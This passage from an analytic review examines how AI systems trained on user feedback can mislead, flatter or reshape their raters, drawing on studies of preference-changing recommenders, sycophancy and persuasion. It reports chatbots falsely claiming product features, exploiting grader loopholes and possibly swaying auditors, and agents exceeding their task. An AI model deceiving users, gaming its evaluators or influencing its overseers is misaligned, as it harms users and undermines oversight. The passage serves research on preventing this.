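Some of the posts make it likely that users had changed, at least by becoming attached to their chatbots. Some had named theirs and relied on it when they felt depressed. But attachment isn't the same as worse judgement or lower standards, and nobody measured these people's loneliness, opinions or tastes before they started. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues had the same problem with its heaviest users, who were lonelier but may have been so from the start.

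A randomized trial could distinguish between the explanations. It would give some people a warm, agreeable model and others a more reserved one for several months, then let everyone choose between them. If the warm model is just a better product, both groups should choose it at about the same rate once they have tried it. If using it creates the attachment, the people who have had it for months should choose it more often and give up more to keep it.

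The people most attached to GPT-4o persuaded OpenAI to keep it running for about six more months. Their campaign couldn't have taught the model to be lovable, because OpenAI had finished training it before the protest began. Any user ratings GPT-4o collected in those extra months came from people who had chosen to stay with it.

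## Training objectives that do not reward changing the evaluator

Suppose using GPT-4o did make people attached to it. OpenAI could base its decision on what those users wanted in August 2025, or on what they would have wanted if they had never used the model. Either could count as giving people what they want, but they may lead to opposite decisions.

A training objective can determine whether a system serves a person's earlier or later preferences, even if its designers never considered the question. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health,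 because she is easier to please without them. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

### A reader who could acquire new tastes

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, and call the result a *Dynamic Reward MDP*. Here θ stands for everything about a person that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change θ as well as the state s, so the transition probabilities have the form

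T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the values one step later.

Suppose the news app shows a reader one story on each of two mornings. It can pick science, crime or outrage, and if it does nothing she gets science. A crime story turns her into a crime fan, an outrage story turns her into an outrage fan, and a science story leaves her tastes as they are. These are invented scores for how much she values each story:

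| Her tastes | Science | Crime | Outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Crime fan | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Outrage fan | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The best policy depends on which tastes we use to score the two mornings:

| Stories shown | Scored by her original tastes | Scored by her tastes at the time | Scored by her final tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, science | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Crime, crime | 6 | **3 + 8 = 11** | 16 |
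| Outrage, outrage | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | **20** |

Showing two kinds of story never gives the highest total in any column. Adding a third morning makes outrage the best choice by her tastes at the time as well, with 20 points against 19 for crime and 15 for science.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general version of this for simple cases where a person has one of two sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the original person ever could, changing her always earns the system more total reward over a long enough horizon.

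### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences they use. The last column shows the choice each would produce for the two mornings.

| Objective | Tastes used to score each story | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at the time | Crime |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Outrage |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Science |
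| Natural shifts | Those she would have had if the app did nothing | Science |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at the time, but the app must not alter them | Science |
| Myopic | Hers at the time, looking only at today's story | Science |
| Privileged | A set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Science |

Five of the eight choose science, but only because it happens to be both the default and her original favourite.

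Recommenders that use reinforcement learning usually maximise real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Wang and colleagues define Pinterest's ideal objective similarly, as a score based on whether the user keeps coming back. The score is the same whether she returns for an old interest or one the site gave her.

Final reward gives a system even more freedom to change the person, because it ignores their earlier preferences. In one of the paper's examples, Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 until he becomes a believer and at +100 afterwards. If the system converts him, its total reward is positive after one step under final reward, but only from the third step under real-time reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, though they acknowledge that these comparisons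 are simplified.

Using people's initial preferences can lock them into those preferences, even though it seems to remove the problem. If Bob is already a believer when developers measure his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep him a believer and convert him again if he loses interest. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, since he will ask for more of the same.

Maximising initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it measures. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates every later step at −10.

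The natural-shifts objective allows for the ways people change on their own. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty on distance from safe shifts is a version of it. But the objective can't reward helping someone improve more than they would have anyway, and it would still make Derek a poet. Privileged reward would also make Derek a poet, and it requires someone to decide which preferences are correct. A myopic objective still permits clickbait.

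Constrained real-time reward rules out influence altogether, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

The last objective, *Pareto-unambiguous desirability* (ParetoUD), permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences she has or could come to have. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without making it worse under another. In the news example, the original reader would reject even a single crime story, so only the default qualifies. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice.

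It isn't always cautious, because the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the default were a blank screen worth 0 to every version of the reader, two outrage stories would qualify. They score 0 by her original tastes, 8 by a crime fan's and 20 by an outrage fan's, and no other pair scores as high by the outrage fan's tastes.

All of this assumes that the system knows the person's possible preferences and exactly how its actions change them. A real system would have to estimate both.

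### Ignoring one route to the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagrams show two routes from a recommendation to a reward, one direct and one through the user's opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training on the direct route only.

They begin by separating out the *delicate* part of the state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical to rank them at all. The objective then scores an action a as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action ā:

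score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed ā. In the news example, the default is science, so the app has to score the second morning by the reader's original tastes whatever it showed on the first. Two outrage stories then score 0 instead of 10 or 20, and there is nothing to gain by changing her.

A toy environment in the paper shows how this differs from trying to keep things as they are. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent scores the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent will use the short path. Similarly,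 a feed trained this way could adapt to a reader who became interested in politics on her own.

Designers need a good deal of causal knowledge to apply this. They have to draw a diagram of what affects what, decide which parts are delicate, observe those parts at least partly, and estimate how they would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make that estimate:

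- simulate the person's tastes under a policy the designers trust
- use a rule for how tastes normally develop
- assume that tastes stay as they are today

A poor estimate can lead to worse recommendations, but it still removes the incentive to change the evaluator as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the system does.

Even a randomized trial can't measure the exact effect over several steps. Suppose a story makes a reader open the app more often, which leads to more clicks and also changes her tastes. The objective requires the number of clicks she would make if she opened the app more often but had the tastes she would have had without the extra visits. No group in a trial will contain such a reader. Programmers can calculate the effect in a simulation or estimate it with further assumptions.

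Carroll, Foote and colleagues group this approach with natural shifts, and it has the same weakness. If Derek's tastes are the delicate part, the score leaves out his later misery because it comes from a change in his tastes.

### Change without an incentive

As with myopic training, removing the incentive to change people doesn't prevent side effects. If the reader had originally scored crime at 6 instead of 3, the path-specific app would still turn her into a crime fan.

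The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues liken a system that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions. The experiment on X is some evidence against this. If the shift in opinions was a by-product of ranking by engagement, removing an incentive to change opinions wouldn't have prevented it.

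Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. They treated readers' interests as delicate and changed the score that decides which recommenders to copy. In one version, the score assumed that readers still had the interests they started with. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default reduced the change in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed the change at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

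Readers' interests still drifted under every method, even with random recommendations, because the drift is built into the simulation. A recommender that predicts well speeds up the drift, whatever its incentives, because it shows readers the same topics more often.

The researchers didn't treat readers' loyalty as delicate, because they consider it fair to win loyalty through good service. As they intended, their method had no appreciable effect on how the mix of active readers changed. A platform that also treated tastes, but not loyalty, as delicate would protect readers' tastes but could still gain by losing readers who are hard to please.

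### Ratings that wait for the outcome

None of these objectives directly deals with raters who are simply mistaken. A shopper may praise a chatbot's choice of television and discover only at home that it's the wrong one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome.

An immediate rating reflects how much the shopper expects to benefit, given what she believes after the conversation, so a chatbot can raise it by making her too optimistic. A rating with hindsight reflects what a separate *world model*, here another language model, predicts will happen after her purchase. That model doesn't receive the conversation, so exaggerating to the shopper doesn't raise the rating. Even if the world model is sometimes wrong, the chatbot can't exploit its errors by misleading her.

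The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of features for three products. The shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn the products' features only by asking the chatbot. Her utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 gave a utility of 0.8.

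With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained models on 200 people, half of whom used each:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
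| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference is large, but people were about equally satisfied with the two models before they learned the outcome. An A/B test that relied on those first ratings would have missed the problem.

The shop is a favourable case for hindsight because the researchers gave each participant a clear requirement, and one fact settled whether the purchase had met it. Participants chose from set questions and got answers generated in advance. A larger Llama model playing the shopper provided the feedback used in training, so the study tests how real people fare with the trained models but not whether their delayed ratings would train a model equally well. Liang and colleagues say that a simple simulation may not be enough for outcomes that unfold over several stages. Advice on whether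 to leave a partner, for example, could take years to judge.

The method has a more basic limit: it assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. Waiting corrects a false belief about a television, but it also gives a system more time to change the rater. If the news app asked its reader for a rating after two outrage stories, she would give them 20. Hindsight therefore helps against misleading people, but it can strengthen the incentive to change their tastes.

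Developers also have practical reasons to prefer immediate ratings. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) points out that comparisons made within a single session are cheap to collect and easy to optimise, while companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and would struggle to turn them into frequent training signals.

*MONA* proposes training a system on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. This training doesn't reward long schemes that the overseer doesn't understand. It can still reward misleading the overseer in a single step, which the paper describes as easier to address. That may be optimistic for persuasive text, given how often Wen and colleagues' graders approved wrong answers.

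### Influence that people want

Preventing all influence would be the wrong aim, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to change. Someone might ask a chatbot to help her get over a fear of public speaking, and a good tutor makes at least some students more interested in algebra.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that the mathematics does not distinguish wanted from unwanted influence. If the outrage stories in the table were poems, the same numbers would describe a reader who at first dislikes poetry and comes to love it, and many people would be glad the app had kept showing them. An objective that uses only those numbers treats both cases alike.

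The two presumably differ in how the change came about, for instance whether the person knew what was happening, had accurate information and could have stopped. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral preferences vary over time. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed views, training should give them more weight. If the answers vary at random, training should use methods that tolerate noise. Developers have to know why the answers changed to choose between these approaches.

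Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest letting people state preferences about the changes themselves, which their model can't express directly. Kanwal and Tran build on this with five constraints on how a system may influence someone:

- It shouldn't increase conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values.
- She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- It should stay within a budget for how much and how fast it changes her preferences.
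- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The influence budget limits how far a person's expected preferences under the system may differ from those under a baseline. The total difference over time must not exceed B, and the difference at any one step must not exceed δ. In education, the baseline could be a human tutor, so that a chatbot could influence a student roughly as much as a tutor would.

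That baseline sensibly answers the objection about education, but the budget compares averages, so a feed that is equally likely to push someone to either political extreme could use up almost none of it. The second constraint resembles final reward, since someone who has become a fan of outrage may well endorse what made her one. The other constraints would have to catch such cases. Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a sketch, leave the limits and measures open, and report no experiments.

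*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes rewarding an assistant for increasing the user's *empowerment*, roughly how much her actions affect what happens next. The assistant completes the obvious, general parts of a task and leaves the rest to her, without having to fit a set of preferences. Flattery earns no direct reward because the objective doesn't include her approval. But a person can have many options and still have been talked out of wanting most of them, so Kanwal and Tran argue that keeping someone's options open also requires attention to her beliefs and preferences.

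Companies may have little reason to adopt these objectives. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers the objection that commercial pressure will push training towards whatever users reward in the moment. It replies that the costs of such training, such as sycophancy, could create pressure in the other direction. Even the production team behind *CharacterFlywheel*, which decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings, used them as one of the scores for ranking candidate answers, so users' approval still had some influence on the model.

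How much a company would lose probably depends on which problem it wants to fix. Waiting for outcomes barely lowered immediate satisfaction in Liang and colleagues' shop, while Carroll and colleagues' penalty on changing preferences reduced simulated engagement by 30%. Neither result comes from a commercial product, but they suggest companies would find it easier to stop rewarding false claims than to give up the engagement that comes from changing people's tastes.

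## What the evidence implies for more capable systems

Companies that go on training with clicks and ratings will do so with increasingly capable models. The worry that those models will change their users more than today's do rests on four premises:

1. AI systems can change what people want or believe.
2. Some of those changes raise the system's score.
3. Stronger models and stronger training find such changes more often.
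4. The people overseeing the system don't notice in time.

If all four premises are true, more capable systems will tend to reshape the people whose feedback trains them. The first two concern only what can happen, so the prediction depends mainly on the third and fourth, which have less evidence.

### How far a chatbot can move someone

The best support for the first premise comes from chatbots instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned the persuader at random and didn't say whether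 it was a person. They instructed the chatbots to persuade by giving information. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

The table shows how far each group of people moved opinions, in points relative to the control chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
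| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to similar lengths and delays, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the 13 conditions in the first two studies, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (0.75). Current models already write far faster than people can,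 so this part of their advantage won't necessarily grow as they become more intelligent.

In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, which matters for chatbots that people use every day.

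The field experiment on X's feed found a small shift in political opinions, while those on Facebook's and Instagram's feeds found none. The first premise is therefore well supported for short-term changes in opinion, but much less so for lasting changes in taste or in the standards people use to rate a chatbot.

### When a change in people pays

The persuasion experiments also show how a system could raise its score by misleading people. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. A chatbot trained on how much people feel they have learned could therefore do well by making more claims, whether or not they were true.

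That fits two other findings. Wen and colleagues' graders approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, and Liang and colleagues' shoppers were satisfied until they learned what they had bought. Wen and colleagues' study has flaws, but there is still fairly good evidence that false beliefs can lead people to approve of a system's output.

There is less evidence that people who have been changed give higher ratings later. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated partisans did so only because they were programmed to. The closest result among real people is that users of Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood, though their ratings of its helpfulness did not show the same increase. Changing people can therefore raise a system's later ratings in principle, and one rating in one trial fits that pattern.

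### Larger models and harder training

"Stronger" can mean a larger model, more effective training, a longer planning horizon or more information about the user. The evidence differs for each.

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 people messages written by 24 models of very different sizes. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does this reliably has little room to improve at it.

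Model size mattered more in live conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 people who each discussed politics with one of 19 models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). There was no reliable trend among models that developers had trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

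What developers do to a model after its basic training can matter more than its size. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by training a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of open models, and made a small one with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained heavily. Copying the most successful past conversations had no significant effect.

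This is the clearest demonstration with real people that selecting for opinion change increases it. However, the researchers selected for it deliberately, and ordinary ratings would reward it only to the extent that people whose opinions changed rate the chatbot higher. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, which their designers hadn't asked for.

Finding ways to exploit an evaluator is a different skill from persuading someone, and the evidence that larger or more accurate models do it more is mixed. In the simulated news feed built by Krueger and colleagues, extra shift appeared only in the more accurate recommenders. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments, larger models exploited gameable users more in two settings and less in a third. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports a clearer threshold in a 2026 study of coding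 tasks graded by a program. Models began to exploit gaps in the grader only at sizes where direct questioning also showed that they understood how the grader worked. The measure of exploitation was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. Because a program has no opinions to change, this result supports only the more general claim that better models find more loopholes.

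Training over longer horizons could make the problem worse by allowing slower forms of influence, or reduce it by revealing the harm they do. Williams and colleagues saw no added harm in their longer-horizon runs, but they write that with stronger long-horizon training algorithms they would "only expect manipulative behaviors to be more effective, not be reduced".

That expectation is reasonable if the feedback stays equally easy to exploit. The 2025 persuasion results suggest slower growth, at least from model size alone. They are also the better evidence about real people, because no researcher had to write the participants' weaknesses into a prompt.

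### What memory changes

Companies increasingly let chatbots remember their users, but personalization made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Giving the chatbot details about a person added 0.43 points, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

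Memory may matter more for what a chatbot learns from feedback. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations with simulated users, with the users' emotional reactions as the reward. In the training set-up they adapted, 24.6% of the users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50% and normally hid each user's wish from the chatbot. They then tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 Reddit posts about disputes, half of them written by people whom other readers had judged to be at fault.

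A chatbot that can't identify the users who want validation could lose the ability to tell who is at fault, or it could keep that ability and side with everyone more readily. To distinguish between these, Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is how often the chatbot sides with people who weren't at fault, F is how often it sides with people who were, and z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the chatbot separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it sides with people more readily.

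The untrained model sided with 61% of the people who weren't at fault and 34% of those who were. This gives a d′, which measures how well it told the groups apart, of about 0.69, and a c, its threshold for siding with someone, of about 0.07. The researchers estimate that raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowers c by 0.46 and raises d′ by 0.12. Applied to the untrained model, those changes would make it side with about 79% of the people who weren't at fault and half of those who were, so it would still distinguish the groups but side with both more often.

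One reason is that a user's first message revealed little about what she wanted. Another is that the chatbot rarely challenged users during training, so it had few chances to learn from the reward that some of them would have preferred to be challenged.

When Zhang and colleagues stated the user's goal during training, the chatbot learned to side with people who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found when their chatbot had notes on its users. A chatbot with a good memory might similarly start to flatter some people heavily instead of flattering everyone a little.

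Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that a user's own feedback could train a chatbot, perhaps without her meaning it to, to behave harmfully only with someone with her profile. They mention memory as one way this might happen. Nobody has shown that it does, and both sets of experiments used simulated users and small models.

### Replacing the user's rating

Developers could reduce the pressure on systems to please users by relying less on user ratings. Some, including the *CharacterFlywheel* team, already do. If companies generally do the same, experiments that reward only a user's reaction will overstate the risk.

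A substitute rating can carry the same bias, however. Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated users' emotional reactions with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rating model had no access to what the user privately wanted, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Still, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% made the chatbot side with at-fault people who had asked for honesty 13 percentage points more often. Under the original reward, the increase was 17 points. The rating model did have access to the users' replies, and it probably rated conversations higher when the users sounded pleased.

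### Whether anyone would notice

The best evidence against the fourth premise is that OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Other developers could do the same.

That update was unusually easy to catch because the flattery reached many people and the change was sudden. OpenAI noticed it, but may have missed a slower change if the version it restored was already too agreeable. Even when a company notices a problem, it may not be free to act on it, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed.

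Standard tests may not detect slower changes. On an existing measure of how validating a reply is, the chatbots trained by Zhang and colleagues scored between 8 points lower and 2 points higher than before, even though they sided with at-fault people 6 to 25 points more often. The measure counts a warm reply as validating even if it also tells the user she was wrong. Scores on a common sycophancy test also barely moved in the main experiments. The researchers found the shift by separating people who were at fault from those who weren't, which any developer could do. This suggests that overseers can detect such a shift if they know to test for it, but it doesn't show that they will.

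Williams and colleagues' benchmark results showed that flattery is even harder to detect when a chatbot flatters only a few users. Most users would have no reason to complain about it.

Some users do notice flattery. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses online discussions, some who felt manipulated stopped having personal conversations with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. That protects them, but it could also remove their objections from the company's data, because users who like flattery would then supply more of the ratings for personal conversations.

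A more persuasive model might also influence its overseers. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a system with the wrong aims could sway the people auditing it. Their participants were members of the public who had no documents to check and no reason to expect deception, so the results don't show how well a trained auditor would resist.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible for changes that are gradual or confined to a few users. The one well-documented case counts against it for large, sudden changes that affect most people.

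### A model that knows what its raters want

A more capable model may be better at understanding what its raters intend. It could recognise that someone who asks for feedback on an essay wants to improve it, even if she would enjoy hearing that it is perfect. It would also be able to earn approval with correct answers more often, so it would have less need to make wrong ones sound convincing. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected rerun of the reading task, training did raise accuracy, which fits this.

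*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also gives some reason for optimism. Carroll, Foote and colleagues observe that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count when preferences change. They think AI assistants may be able to reach similar compromises.

But a model's ability to infer what someone intends doesn't change what training rewards. If a user praises flattery, training will favour flattery even when the model can infer that the user wanted criticism. The signal-detection results give a small example of this. The chatbot still distinguished people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it sided with both groups more often. At-fault posters who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong got almost the same increase in support (11 points) as those who made no request (13 points).

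Studies of finished models also give little sign that capability alone cures sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, released eleven months later. Scores on a difficult science test rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, but resistance to sycophancy was almost unchanged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure in 18.0% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13.0%. GPT-4.1's lower figure may be misleading because it already tended to accept claims as true before any pressure, so it had little room to become more agreeable.

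The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out a user's biases. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) examines eight failures in which a frontier model solved a maths problem correctly, noted that the hint in the question was wrong, and then gave the hint as its answer. Eight cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can work out the right answer and still give a wrong one.

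Training starts from a model that already has tendencies, and a small reward for flattery may not be enough to overcome them. Eshuijs and colleagues found that safety training protected vulnerable users in therapy conversations, especially when the model was larger. A more capable model's better understanding could therefore help if earlier training has taught it to act on that understanding, but it gives little protection if later training steadily rewards the opposite, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

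### Three separate conclusions

Three claims each need their own evidence: that a system trained on human feedback can change the people who give that feedback, that this will get worse with more capable systems, and that such systems will try to do it. People sometimes infer each claim from the one before it.

Training on feedback can clearly teach a system to exploit the people who give it. Several groups have shown this in simulated users, with different models and training algorithms. Training has also taught recommenders to change their users' preferences, but only in simulations designed so that those preferences were easy to change and exploiting them increased the recommender's reward. No published study has followed the whole process in real people, in which a system changes their preferences, gets a higher score as a result, and learns from that score.

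Whether more capable systems will change people more depends on what makes them more capable. Training models to persuade makes them more persuasive, and increasing their size helps modestly. Giving them more information about users can make harm more targeted. The evidence that larger models exploit evaluators more is mixed, and there is almost no evidence on whether they cause more lasting changes in people. Russell, Krueger and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues all give coherent reasons to expect the effect to grow with capability, but their reasons apply to systems that keep learning from feedback they can influence. Munger and Phillips's work on YouTube gives a reason not to assume that a real platform fits that description, since a growing audience for extreme videos may have held its views all along.

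None of the cases shows that a system would aim to change its evaluators. The persuasive chatbots were following instructions, and those that learned to flatter could have learned it by trial and error. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' computer systems. These incidents are evidence that agents can act beyond their assigned task, but not that they try to change the people who rate them.

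The booking chatbot comes closest to appearing to have such a goal. With filtering, it switched from lying to talking users out of booking, much as a person with a fixed aim would try another method. But it found the new method only through further rounds of training, and the ratings would have favoured that method whether or not the chatbot had any aim. A system that pursued high ratings as a goal could switch methods within a single conversation, without retraining, when it found the first one blocked.
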